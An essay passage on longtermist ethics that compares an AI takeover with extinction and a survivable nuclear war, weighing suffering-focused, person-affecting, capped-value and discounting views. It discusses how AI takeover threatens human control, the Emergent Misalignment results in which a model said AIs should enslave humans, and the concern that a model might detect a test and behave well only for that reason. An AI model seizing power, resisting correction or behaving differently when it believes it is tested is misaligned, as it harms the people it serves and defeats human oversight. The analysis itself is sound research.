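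The *m* in the formula is an average over only the AIs that seize power, which may be worse than AIs in general. Davidson expects AIs on average to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. But if an AI takes over, its makers have clearly failed to make it cooperative, and they may well have failed to give it good aims too.

Suppose half of all AIs have good aims and would produce a future as valuable as ours, while the other half would produce a future with no value. If good and bad AIs were equally likely to seize power, *m* would be 0.5. If 5 per cent of the good AIs and 20 per cent of the bad ones would seize power, only one takeover in five would be by a good AI, and *m* would fall to 0.2.

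Davidson thinks this effect is moderate. An AI's willingness to seize power depends mainly on whether it respects laws, property and human control, and only partly on its long-term aims. An AI that badly wanted to cure every disease might take over in order to do so. Developers might be able to teach AIs good aims but find it very hard to teach them to accept correction, in which case many of the AIs that took over would have good aims.

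A reader of the note added that alignment work makes the most difference in worlds where it narrowly succeeds or narrowly fails. If it narrowly fails, an AI that takes over is more likely to have kept some human values, so the takeovers we could most easily prevent may be less bad than average.

### How good a human-run future would be

Because *m* is a ratio, it also depends on how well humans would do. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Better Futures* essays (2025) argue that a surviving civilisation could easily miss most of the value within its reach, even if it were rich, free and peaceful. A single lasting moral mistake might be enough, such as treating digital minds as property, giving distant galaxies to whoever arrives first, or being wrong about which lives are worth creating. Such mistakes need not look like disasters to the people making them. Most people in today's rich countries live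 comfortably, for example, but those countries also farm billions of animals in miserable conditions.

Mistakes can remove most of the future's value if their effects multiply. Suppose a civilisation has to get five things right, each is scored from 0 to 1, and the value of the future is the product of the scores. A civilisation that scores 0.5 on all five achieves about 3 per cent of the best possible result, and one that scores 0.1 on one and 1 on the rest achieves 10 per cent.

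Mistreating AIs could be such a mistake. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from becoming a threat to us without mistreating them. A civilisation could keep control of its AIs by methods that wrong most of the minds in it.

Humans might also fail because a few of them seize power with the help of AI. Davidson leans towards thinking this would be worse than an AI takeover. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and someone who takes over the world is likely to be worse than the average person. A dictator seems more likely than an AI to be vengeful or sadistic, and might make stupid and enormously harmful mistakes.

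One reader disagreed, arguing that dictators rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies, so most of the universe might be pretty good even if the dictator's surroundings were dreadful. Another replied that anyone who wanted power badly enough would seize distant matter too, if only to stay alive as long as physics allowed.

Davidson compares two takeovers, but the human-run future lost to a war or an AI takeover might have been democratic or dictatorial. His argument is still a reason to lower the expected value of that future. If a third of human-run futures ended in dictatorships worth nothing, their average value would be a third lower than if none did, and an AI-run future would be worth 50% more relative to that average.

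### How the ranking changes with *m*

The table compares a takeover with three other disasters, assuming each has happened. In the last two columns, others replace a quarter of the lost value if humanity doesn't survive or recover. A figure of 2 would mean that the takeover loses twice as much value as the other disaster.

| *m* | Value lost in a takeover | Compared with extinction, no replacement | Compared with extinction, a quarter replaced | Compared with a war with a 90% chance of recovery |
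|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If nobody would replace us after extinction, a takeover is less bad than extinction whenever *m* is above zero. If others would replace a quarter of the lost value, *m* must be above 0.25. Christiano's guess is exactly 0.25, so on these assumptions a takeover and extinction would be equally bad. But a takeover is less bad than a nuclear war from which humanity would probably recover only if *m* is above 0.925. An AI that preserved half the value of the future would still destroy far more than such a war. So even modestly valuable AI successors could make a takeover less bad than extinction, but they would have to do almost as well as humans to make it less bad than a survivable nuclear war.

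Lower expectations of humanity can raise *m* a great deal. The next table measures the AI's future against the best possible future.

| Share of the best possible future an AI would achieve | *m* if humans would achieve all of it | *m* if humans would achieve a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 |

An AI that achieved 5 per cent of what is possible would preserve half the value of a human-run future that achieved 10 per cent. One that achieved 50 per cent would make the takeover an improvement, on the total view. But this argument holds only if the AI's prospects stay the same when we lower our estimate for humans. If only a very narrow range of futures is good, an AI with different values may fall further short than we do. If the same causes reduce the value of both futures by nine tenths, the share preserved, *m*,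 doesn't change. If the AI's goals leave out wellbeing, *m* is zero, however badly humans would have done. A lower estimate for humans also raises the relative value of any aliens or later species, so extinction would lose less too.

If a surviving humanity would achieve only a tenth of the best possible future's value, catastrophes matter less compared with our own failings. A 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything would then mean an expected loss of 1 per cent of the best possible future's value. The 90 per cent chance that humanity survives but wastes the other nine tenths would mean an expected loss of 81 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want more effort to go into improving the future if we survive, as well as into surviving.

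### Evidence that could change *m*

Research on machine consciousness bears on the first premise. Shiller and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combined a range of theories of consciousness into one probabilistic assessment of AI systems. They found evidence against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but it was not decisive and was much weaker than the evidence against simpler programs being conscious. Better evidence that language models are conscious would raise *m* only somewhat, because a superintelligence might do most of its work with specialised systems that feel nothing.

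Experiments on how training shapes an AI's values bear on the second premise. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user wasn't told about. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The result supports Davidson's expectation that AI values will follow human concepts, since the model became something like a human villain. It also makes those values less reassuring, because human concepts include cruelty, and a cruel AI could push *m* below zero.

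It would be more useful to know whether an AI still behaves well once it no longer needs anyone's approval. Davidson predicted in the discussion of his note that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would stay kind to a person it had complete power over. Researchers could test this by convincing a model that it had taken over the world, but a capable enough model might detect the deception and behave well for that reason.

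Developers could also try to raise *m* directly. Davidson suggests training a programming AI in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes rewarding it for how it treats them, instead of training it alone on tasks that a computer grades. He thinks an AI trained this way would be less likely to attempt a takeover, and more likely to create a good future if it did take over.

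## The view that suffering should weigh most

The future an AI creates could contain vast suffering even if the AI were not cruel, and that would make *m* negative. Some writers think this possibility should dominate the comparison. They consider a universe full of minds in agony the worst outcome, far worse than an empty universe.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk as a risk whose bad outcome would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Bostrom's 2013 chart of risks by scope and intensity included the label "hellish" beyond "terminal", but he placed no outcomes under it. Sotala and Gloor add some. As evidence that people recognise fates worse than death, they cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated being unable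 to get out of bed, or relying on a feeding tube, as worse than dying.

Such an outcome could affect only a small fraction of lives. If the future held 10⁵² digital lives and one in a billion was hellish, there would be 10⁴³ hellish lives in an otherwise wonderful universe. Classical utilitarians, who count equal amounts of happiness and suffering as equally important, could accept this because the happiness would outweigh the suffering. They would reject a future in which miserable lives outnumbered happy ones across all of time.

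### How much weight suffering gets

People give suffering extra weight for several moral reasons. One is that helping the worst off matters more than helping those who are already doing well. Another is that creating someone who suffers is bad for that person, while never being created harms nobody. Some people believe no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for torture. On a view with roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism, happiness is the absence of suffering, so creating happy beings in an empty universe adds no value.

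Critics of equal weighting also object that, on the total view, a world of extremely happy people with no suffering could be worse than a world with a larger population in constant agony, if the second world also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. But strict priority for suffering implies that an empty universe would be better than a paradise of any size in which one person was tortured, which many people find just as hard to accept.

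The weight given to suffering can reverse the ranking of catastrophes. Suppose, for illustration, that a human-run future would contain 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and an AI-run future 1 unit of happiness and 2 of suffering. Suppose also that nobody replaces us after extinction, leaving an empty universe worth 0. The table shows the value of each outcome when suffering is multiplied by different weights and then subtracted from happiness.

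| Weight on suffering | Human-run future | AI-run future | Loss from extinction | Loss from a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | −1 | 99 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | −19 | 90 | 109 |
| 1,000 | −900 | −1,999 | −900 | 1,099 |

With equal weights, the losses from takeover and extinction are almost the same. At a weight of 10, the takeover is about a fifth worse, because a nuclear war that killed everyone would prevent a good future but create no lasting suffering. At a weight of 1,000, human expansion is worse than an empty universe, so the loss from extinction is negative. The scale that sets a human-run future at 1 then no longer works, because dividing −1,999 by −900 gives an *m* of 2.2, which wrongly ranks the AI's future above ours.

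If humanity survived a nuclear war, recovery would be the best outcome on the total view. Someone who gives suffering a very high weight might instead fear recovery, because the recovered civilisation could spread suffering through space and might have harsher values than ours.

Advocates of this view nonetheless argue against trying to bring about extinction. Doing so would disregard everyone who wants humanity to continue and destroy any chance of cooperating with people who have other values. The attempt might also cause a catastrophe that leaves survivors in a worse world. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce the risk of either extinction or extreme suffering without increasing the other.

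### How an AI's future could come to contain suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of a large project, suffering that powerful agents inflict on purpose, and suffering that arises in nature without anyone's involvement. A misaligned AI could cause the first two kinds.

A misaligned superintelligence could cause suffering most directly through its workforce. Pain evolved as a way to guide behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence might therefore build robots or sub-programs that feel pain, if that made them work better. These programs, which Sotala and Gloor call suffering subroutines, might feel no pleasure, because an AI that wanted obedient workers would have little use for joy. According to one psychological theory, joy prompts open-ended play that builds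 skills and friendships, while negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running away.

How many of a misaligned superintelligence's workers would suffer depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, perhaps few workers would have one, but if very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI could create enormous numbers of suffering minds without trying to. Even an AI with the goals of a classical utilitarian might use suffering robots to settle space if designing happier ones would delay creating far more happy lives.

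Simulations are a second source of suffering. Bostrom described an AI that simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in various situations to study human psychology, and then destroys them. He calls this problem "mind crime". The AI might also simulate the evolution of life to estimate how likely it is to meet aliens, which could repeat the suffering of every animal that has starved or been eaten on Earth, perhaps many times over.

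Conflict could give an AI a reason to cause suffering deliberately. For example, it could threaten to create billions of tortured minds unless a rival gives up territory. The threat works only if the rival cares about suffering, so a compassionate AI among ruthless ones could provoke such threats. For the same reason, Sotala and Gloor warn against giving an AI the simple fallback goal of reducing suffering in case its main goal fails.

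The last mechanism is a nearly right goal. An AI that tried to make as many happy minds as possible, but misunderstood happiness, could fill the galaxies with minds that suffer. An AI that learned human values from history might also learn some of the worst ones. For example, some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams, which they thought mattered more than the pain. If an AI contains a complete description of what humans value and tries to maximise it, a small error, such as a reversed sign, could make the AI minimise it instead. Yudkowsky has suggested never giving an AI such a description, so that no simple error could direct it towards what we would find worse than death.

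These near misses complicate the case for alignment research. Davidson's reader welcomed the human values that a narrowly misaligned AI might keep. People who worry most about suffering see those values as a danger, because an AI that keeps them might take more interest in minds than one that wants only paperclips. Successful alignment work would still prevent suffering, since a compassionate superintelligence would avoid creating workers and simulations that suffer.

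Humans could cause the same kinds of suffering without an AI takeover. People might fill video games with conscious characters who exist to be hurt. They might also give everyone alive a galaxy to rule without restrictions, and some of those rulers would be sadists. Competition might favour anxious or miserable digital workers if they turn out to be more productive than happy ones. New technology has often harmed those with no say in its use, as industrial farming has harmed animals.

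### One chance in 10²²

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, shows that human survival could have negative expected value even for someone who gives no special weight to suffering in ordinary cases. This point is part of a discussion of the idea that there is an upper limit on how good the world can be.

One argument for this view starts with an imagined society of a hundred billion people who are free, peaceful and wonderfully happy. Many of us would say that this society already has a large part of the value that any future could have, and that making it ten times bigger would not make it nearly ten times better. But a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain does seem to get about ten times worse if it is made ten times bigger. So there may be a limit to how good a future can be, but not to how bad it can be.

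There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. Set the cap on goodness at 1 and suppose that the happy society comes close to it. Suppose also that a single star system devoted to suffering is as bad as that society is good, so that it is worth −1. If every system in reach were used this way, the future would be worth −10²². Let *ε* be the probability of this, and let every other future be worth 1, the most the cap allows. The expected value of survival is then approximately:

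1 − *ε* × 10²²

This is negative whenever *ε* is greater than one in 10²². Nobody could be confident that the chance is smaller than that.

The result depends almost entirely on capping how good a future can be but not how bad. If goodness also grew with the number of star systems, the best future would be worth +10²² and would exactly offset the worst one if the two were equally likely. The argument also assumes that we should weigh outcomes strictly by probability, however small, and that extinction would leave the universe empty. If another species later settled the same star systems, it might bring the same tiny chance of the worst future.

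MacAskill and Assadi criticise a defence of maxipok based on the premise that value has a low cap and nearly every surviving society comes close to it. If badness has no cap, the same premise makes promoting extinction look like one of the best things anyone could do, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends. They offer this as an objection to the defence, not a case for extinction. A defender could cap badness too, but MacAskill and Assadi find this very implausible, since any hell, however bad, seems to become twice as bad if it is made big enough. A defender could also refuse to be guided by tiny probabilities of enormous badness. But capped value was appealing partly because it stopped tiny chances of enormous value from dominating our decisions, and uncapped badness brings that problem back.

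### The case that survival is good in expectation

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach the opposite conclusion about survival in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Their conclusion is about extinction risks from causes other than AI, and they treat misaligned AI separately.

They first ask what would happen if today's world simply spread through space, and get no clear answer. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably don't have good lives, and wild animals may not either. In their model, the future is positive if each creature's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals far more weight.

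Their main argument is about what future people or other beings will want. These beings could want what we would want after careful reflection, be indifferent to it, or want the exact opposite. Since there are so many things to want, it would be a strange coincidence if our descendants valued precisely what we find terrible. Many people are kind to strangers or wish them well, and few want strangers to suffer for its own sake.

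Indifference can still do great harm, as it does in factory farming, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that many of the suffering risks people discuss are side effects. They answer that a mind designed to be happy would contain far more happiness than a working mind would contain suffering. Suppose 99 per cent of resources support workers who suffer slightly, and 1 per cent supports minds built for joy, which produce a thousand times as much happiness per unit of resources as the workers produce suffering. The suffering comes to 99 and the happiness to 1,000. On these invented figures, the future is good unless suffering counts more than about ten times as much as happiness.

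Sotala and Gloor discuss a similar argument by Shulman and caution that someone who doesn't want suffering for its own sake might still build minds designed for agony to extort others. Another critic thinks good futures may require many things to go right together, whereas suffering alone is enough to make a future bad. If so, people who tried to create joy might often produce much less value than they intended.

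Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider whether our descendants could decide not to settle space if it looked likely to go badly. They think this option is worth little, because people wise enough to stop for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, and the agents who would cause the most suffering wouldn't stop.

Two further arguments make human survival look better, even to pessimists. First, if humans disappeared, other beings with values further from ours might spread through space, and humans who survived might find and relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Second, efforts to prevent extinction also tend to prevent smaller catastrophes and promote peace. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing those catastrophes is about half the benefit of preventing extinction.

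For people who care overwhelmingly about suffering, targeted work against extinction from non-AI causes is probably unexciting or neutral. Preventing a misaligned AI from causing extinction is probably good even on that view, because the AI would settle space. So people who disagree about whether human survival is good can agree that an AI takeover would be worse than a war that kills everyone.

### Whether anyone would produce suffering on this scale

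Soares thinks there is almost no chance that a misaligned AI would create a future worse than an empty universe. Sotala and Gloor consider suffering risks and extinction comparably likely. These estimates do not directly conflict, because a suffering risk can come true in a future that contains even more happiness. One advocate of prioritising suffering thinks futures full of agony with hardly any happiness are very rare, and expects a typical AI-run future to contain vast amounts of both.

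Soares allows a 10 per cent chance of a future with much conscious experience that is no better than an empty universe. Suppose such a future held equal amounts of happiness and suffering, each a tenth of the happiness in a human-run future. With equal weights, the two would cancel out and *m* would be zero. If suffering counted eleven times as much as happiness, this future would be about as bad as the human-run future was good, ignoring any suffering in the human-run future. A 10 per cent chance of it would bring the average *m* down to −0.1. A takeover would then destroy 10 per cent more value than a war that killed everyone, even if Soares were right about how likely each kind of future is.

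At equal weights, the disagreement is mostly about AI engineering. An AI that ran its factories with unconscious machines and never met a rival would create little suffering, while one that needed billions of minds that learn from pain might create a great deal. Sotala and Gloor call for research into the biological and computational basis of suffering, which could show whether such minds would need to suffer. Perhaps designers could build minds that respond to degrees of pleasure instead, so that a worker would notice a mistake by feeling slightly less happy.

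## The view that astronomical numbers should not decide the comparison

In the comparisons so far, which catastrophe is worst depends mostly on what humanity would lose in distant galaxies. There are several arguments against this approach. Humanity may always face a high risk of extinction, and so never reach those galaxies. We may owe nothing to people who will never exist. Value may have a ceiling, or a tiny chance of an enormous gain may deserve less weight than its expected value implies. Our influence may fade over time, or the distant future may count for less because it is distant. All of these would make the losses from catastrophes smaller, but not all in the same proportion, so they can also change which catastrophe is worst.

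### If the risk never goes away

Many people who think that reducing existential risk has astronomical value also think the risk is very high. The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that the second belief undermines the first. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same probability of extinction, *h*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *h*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is:

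*v*(1 − *h*) + *v*(1 − *h*)² + *v*(1 − *h*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *h*)/*h*

This comes to 4*v*, the value of just four centuries, if *h* is 20 per cent, and to the value of nearly a thousand centuries if *h* is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose we could remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. Surviving this century is worth *v*/*h*, which is the century's own value plus the expected value of everything afterwards. Removing the risk raises the chance of survival by *h*, so the gain is *h* × *v*/*h* = *v*, or one century's worth of value, whatever *h* is. A higher risk gives us more to remove but makes the future we save worth less, and the two effects cancel. Cutting the risk by a fixed amount, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is however worth a hundred times more if *h* is 0.2 per cent than if it is 20 per cent.

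Reducing this century's risk can have only modest value even if later centuries are worth much more. *High risk, low reward* also considers a future in which the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from today. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 50,000*v* if *h* is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5*v* if *h* is 20 per cent.

A companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), applies the same correction to published estimates of future lives. One estimate is that the Milky Way could support 10²⁵ lives per century and 10³⁶ in total. With a 20 per cent existential risk in every century, the expected total falls to 4 × 10²⁵. Even this figure is too high, because it assumes that the galaxy is full from the start. Settlers travelling at almost the speed of light would need about a thousand centuries to cross it,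 and the chance of surviving that long would be about one in 10⁹⁷.

The solar system is much closer, and by the same estimates it could hold 10¹⁹ lives per century, a billion times as many as Earth. A lasting risk of 20 per cent per century puts the galaxies out of reach, but if humanity could settle the solar system within three centuries, it would have a slightly better than even chance of surviving to do so. Extinction could therefore still prevent far more lives than Earth alone could ever hold at that level of risk.

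People may also choose not to fill the space available. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates stay below replacement and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. He thinks better technology is unlikely to reverse the trend, since fertility has fallen even as washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment have made having children easier. Falling birth rates reduce the value of a human-run future but not the size of a future run by an AI that can copy itself.

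### Whether the danger could pass

The best reply to Thorstad is that the risk is high now but will become very low if we survive the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the time of perils. Thorstad accepts that reducing risk could have astronomical value if the period is short and the centuries after it are very safe. The table uses his figures to show how many centuries' worth of value we would gain by cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent.

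| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend should do a great deal to survive until Monday. If the same daily risk lasted all year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and would do better to enjoy the time she had. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep its risk of extinction down to roughly two in a million per century.

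Thorstad doubts the usual explanations of why risk would fall so far. One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting together instead of as rival nations. But India and China each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people already, so a united humanity would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country does now. Thorstad thinks even a twentyfold increase would not strengthen the motive to reduce risk nearly enough. Another explanation, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from new technology, not from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it.

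He leaves aside a third explanation, that advanced AI will end the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. People who argue that the future will be safe often rely on something like this. If it is right, a takeover destroys civilisation's means of becoming safe as well as everything else. A nuclear war would do nearly as much damage if the survivors could never build an aligned superintelligence, because they would remain in danger until something killed them.

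If the risk of extinction never falls, a survivable war becomes much worse compared with extinction. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century, each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and a war makes the next two centuries worthless but changes nothing afterwards. Those two centuries account for 0.8*v* + 0.64*v* of an expected 4*v*, so the war destroys 36 per cent as much value as extinction would. If humanity could expect to last for billions of years, the same war would destroy almost nothing by comparison.

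Lasting risk has an even larger effect on *m*, the relative value of an AI-run future, because the AI might face much less risk than we do. An AI that lasted ten million centuries and produced a thousandth of *v* in each would produce 10,000*v* in total. That is 2,500 times the value that humanity could expect if it faced a 20 per cent risk, so *m* would be 2,500. If each of the AI's centuries were bad by the same amount instead, *m* would be −2,500. The losses from takeover and extinction shrink together only if humans and AIs face similar dangers.

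### If only existing people count

On a person-affecting view, it doesn't matter how many people the galaxies could hold. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would shorten the lives of the six billion people then alive by an average of 40 years. For today's eight billion people, that would be 320 billion years of life. He put such a loss in the same range as the losses from poverty, hunger and disease, so someone with this view should regard preventing extinction as very important, but not overriding everything else.

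On this view, catastrophes rank mainly by how many people they kill and how much the survivors suffer. A takeover that killed nobody and left people comfortable could be much less bad than a nuclear war that killed a billion people and starved many of the survivors. The total view usually gives the opposite ranking, because humanity might recover from the war.

Parfit's objection about which people will exist applies here, but Bostrom has a reply that accepts the person-affecting view. Medicine might let some people now alive share in the settlement of space, and he thought technological forecasts were wrong too often for anyone to justify putting the chance of this below about 1 per cent. If survival would give each of us a 1 per cent chance of a million more good years, then each person would lose 10,000 expected years in addition to the 40, making extinction about 250 times worse.

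Extra years or resources might eventually stop making people much happier. Bill Gates, for example, does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. Bostrom answers that future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and that nobody has shown that the benefits of these must level off. If they don't, the comparison again involves astronomical numbers, now as benefits to people who already exist.

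These benefits make delay much worse. A nuclear war that set medicine back by a century would leave survivors almost no chance of a very long life, since they would die before their descendants made up the lost progress. In the example, a survivor would lose nearly as much as someone the bombs killed. On the total view, the same delay would hardly matter. The effect of a takeover would depend on the AI, which could let everyone die of old age or keep them alive for a million years while giving up almost nothing.

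### Three verdicts on extinction by AI

There are more than two positions on what makes extinction bad. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts them by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. Torres is sceptical that AI will kill everyone, but asks what would be bad about extinction if it did.

On *equivalence views*, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that causes it. If an AI killed everyone with drones and engineered diseases, that would be the worst possible catastrophe, because it would have the most victims. But if the AI used honest arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and the last people died peacefully 120 years later, nothing bad would have happened. If it killed everyone instantly and painlessly, whether that was bad would depend on whether death harms the person who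 dies. Torres holds a version of this view and still thinks we have very strong reasons to prevent a violent extinction. People who knew that nobody would live after them might suffer a despair that other disasters don't cause.

On *further-loss views*, the absence of humanity is bad in addition to any suffering and death caused by extinction. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". On such a view, the AI that persuaded everyone not to have children would have caused a disaster too. The total view is a further-loss view, but others don't count future lives at all. Some people regret that nobody would finish the scientific projects begun by earlier generations, or that nobody would remember the dead. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler lists singing,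 friendship, family celebrations and jokes among the things that would be lost.

These losses may differ from one extinction to another. An AI might complete our theories of physics and preserve our libraries, which a virus would not do. Someone who cared most about knowledge could therefore consider an AI takeover the lesser loss. Neither the AI nor the virus would preserve human friendship or family life. Torres notes that if the AI counted as one of humanity's descendants and mattered morally at least as much as we do, its killing of everyone now alive would be closer to genocide than to human extinction.

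*Pro-extinctionists* believe that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Very few of them defend killing people, and one of the best known, David Benatar, accepts only voluntary childlessness. They could therefore condemn a massacre by AI and still think the world better off without people. If their reason is that existence involves suffering, whether extinction is an improvement depends on what the AI does next. A virus that left the universe empty would prevent future suffering, but an AI that filled it with suffering workers would not.

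### Tiny chances and capped value

Strictly maximising expected value can also lead to choices that almost nobody would make. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She wins £2 if this takes one toss, £4 if it takes two, £8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds £1 to her expected winnings, and there is no limit to the number of possible results. In theory she should therefore pay any price to play, but few people would pay even £100.

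Astronomical numbers of future lives produce gambles of the same kind. If the future could hold 10⁵² lives, an action with a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of securing that future is worth a trillion lives in expectation, which is more than an action that would certainly save everyone now alive. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. However large the sacrifice and however small the probability of success, some prize would be large enough to justify the sacrifice.

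One reply is that we can refuse to gamble on tiny probabilities and still worry about AI or nuclear war, because many people who study these disasters think they are much more likely than that. A government that could cut the chance of an AI takeover from 5 to 4 per cent would not be acting on a tiny probability, but a single donor or researcher might be, since her own chance of making the difference could be minute. Refusing such gambles may therefore change what she should do, but not how bad each catastrophe would be.

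Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on value. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a capped version of the total view, on which value rises with total wellbeing but levels off below a fixed maximum. No outcome can then be worth more than the maximum, so a small enough chance of a good outcome never justifies a large, certain loss. The view has some intuitive support, since few of us would exchange MacAskill and Assadi's happy society of a hundred billion people for a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better.

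A ceiling on value could greatly reduce the loss from some takeovers. Suppose one flourishing star system would achieve 90 per cent of the maximum possible value. If a misaligned AI leaves humans the solar system and does nothing good or bad elsewhere, *m* is at least 0.9. Without a ceiling, *m* would be about 10⁻²², because roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. Extinction would still lose everything if nobody replaced us, so it would be far worse than this takeover. Bostrom's permanent stagnation could also lose little value if people on Earth lived well for long enough.

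MacAskill and Assadi raise several objections to capping value. The cap must be high enough that the world is not already close to it, or saving the future would add very little. A cap also makes our choices depend on things that seem irrelevant, because the good we could do by saving a civilisation would vary with how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or with whether there are aliens in a galaxy we will never visit.

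The capped view also makes little difference if the universe already contains enormous numbers of aliens. Anything humanity could add would then be a small fraction of the total, and over so small a range the curve relating wellbeing to value is almost straight. Adding twice as much wellbeing would be about twice as good, so someone with the capped view would rank catastrophes almost as they would on the ordinary total view. The cap would stop astronomical numbers from deciding the comparison only if the universe were fairly empty. A defender could apply the cap to life from Earth alone, but would need to explain why happy aliens don't count towards it.

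### Effects that fade

Even if the distant future matters, our actions today may make little lasting difference to it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney calls this the epistemic challenge to longtermism. His model, as Thorstad describes it, compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One is certain to provide 10,000 years of healthy life, and the other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The model assumes that if humanity survives, it spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star it settles adds 5 per cent as much value as Earth. But it also assumes a fixed chance each year that something, such as a later extinction, wipes out the difference the money made.

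On Tarsney's assumptions, spending the money on survival is better in expectation if the chance of the difference disappearing is below 0.0135 per cent a year, or about 1.3 per cent a century. Thorstad objects that settlers would probably fill one planet before moving to the next. If this takes a thousand years and the next star is five light years away, they advance at only a two-hundredth of the speed of light. The chance must then be below about 0.145 per cent a century for spending on survival to be better.

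The two figures show how much depends on this chance. The number of stars that settlers can reach grows with the cube of time, so the value of settling them is proportional to the cube of the settlers' speed and inversely proportional to the fourth power of the yearly chance. Slowing the settlers by a factor of 20 divides the value by 8,000, but cutting the yearly chance by a factor of ten multiplies it by 10,000.

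Uncertainty about the yearly risk therefore strengthens the longtermist's case. Someone who thinks the risk is probably high, but sees a 1 per cent chance that it is ten times lower, should multiply her estimate of the value of distant stars by about a hundred. A problem with this reply is that considering more extreme possibilities would make the result depend on smaller and smaller probabilities, as in the St Petersburg game.

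The difference made by preventing a catastrophe can disappear in two ways. The future we saved may be lost later, which is equally likely whether we prevented a war or a takeover, unless preventing one leaves us in more danger than preventing the other. Or, if the catastrophe had happened, survivors or aliens might have repaired the damage. A superintelligence that had locked in its goals would try to prevent such a repair, so the effects of a takeover might last longest. But their duration matters little if the saved future would probably be lost within a few centuries anyway.

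### Discounting and the gamble on AI

Economists usually give future wellbeing less weight the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the whole future is worth only about 33 years at today's level of wellbeing, however long it lasts. The main objection is that suffering hurts no less because it happens later. At 3 per cent, one death today outweighs three million deaths 500 years from now. Utilitarians generally reject this kind of discounting, though they can accept giving less weight to a future that might never happen. Mathematically, a constant risk of extinction works like a discount rate, with a risk of 20 per cent a century equivalent to a rate of about 0.22 per cent a year.

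*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses discounting to calculate how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In its model, AI performs every economically valuable task better than people, but growth explodes only if the AI also takes over important decisions, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. Growiec and Prettner call this a takeover even if the AI has good goals. Humanity then prospers if the AI is aligned and also *corrigible*, which means that its goals can be corrected as people learn more and remain sound as it improves itself. Otherwise, humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power.

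They describe five ways in which this could go wrong:

- The AI cares only about something useless to humans, such as paperclips.
- Its idea of human welfare leaves out something essential, such as fresh water or oxygen.
- Its idea of welfare includes something lethal, such as a new addictive drug.
- The growth it produces has side effects, such as pollution, that gradually make extinction more likely.
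- The AI stops working after people have come to depend on it.

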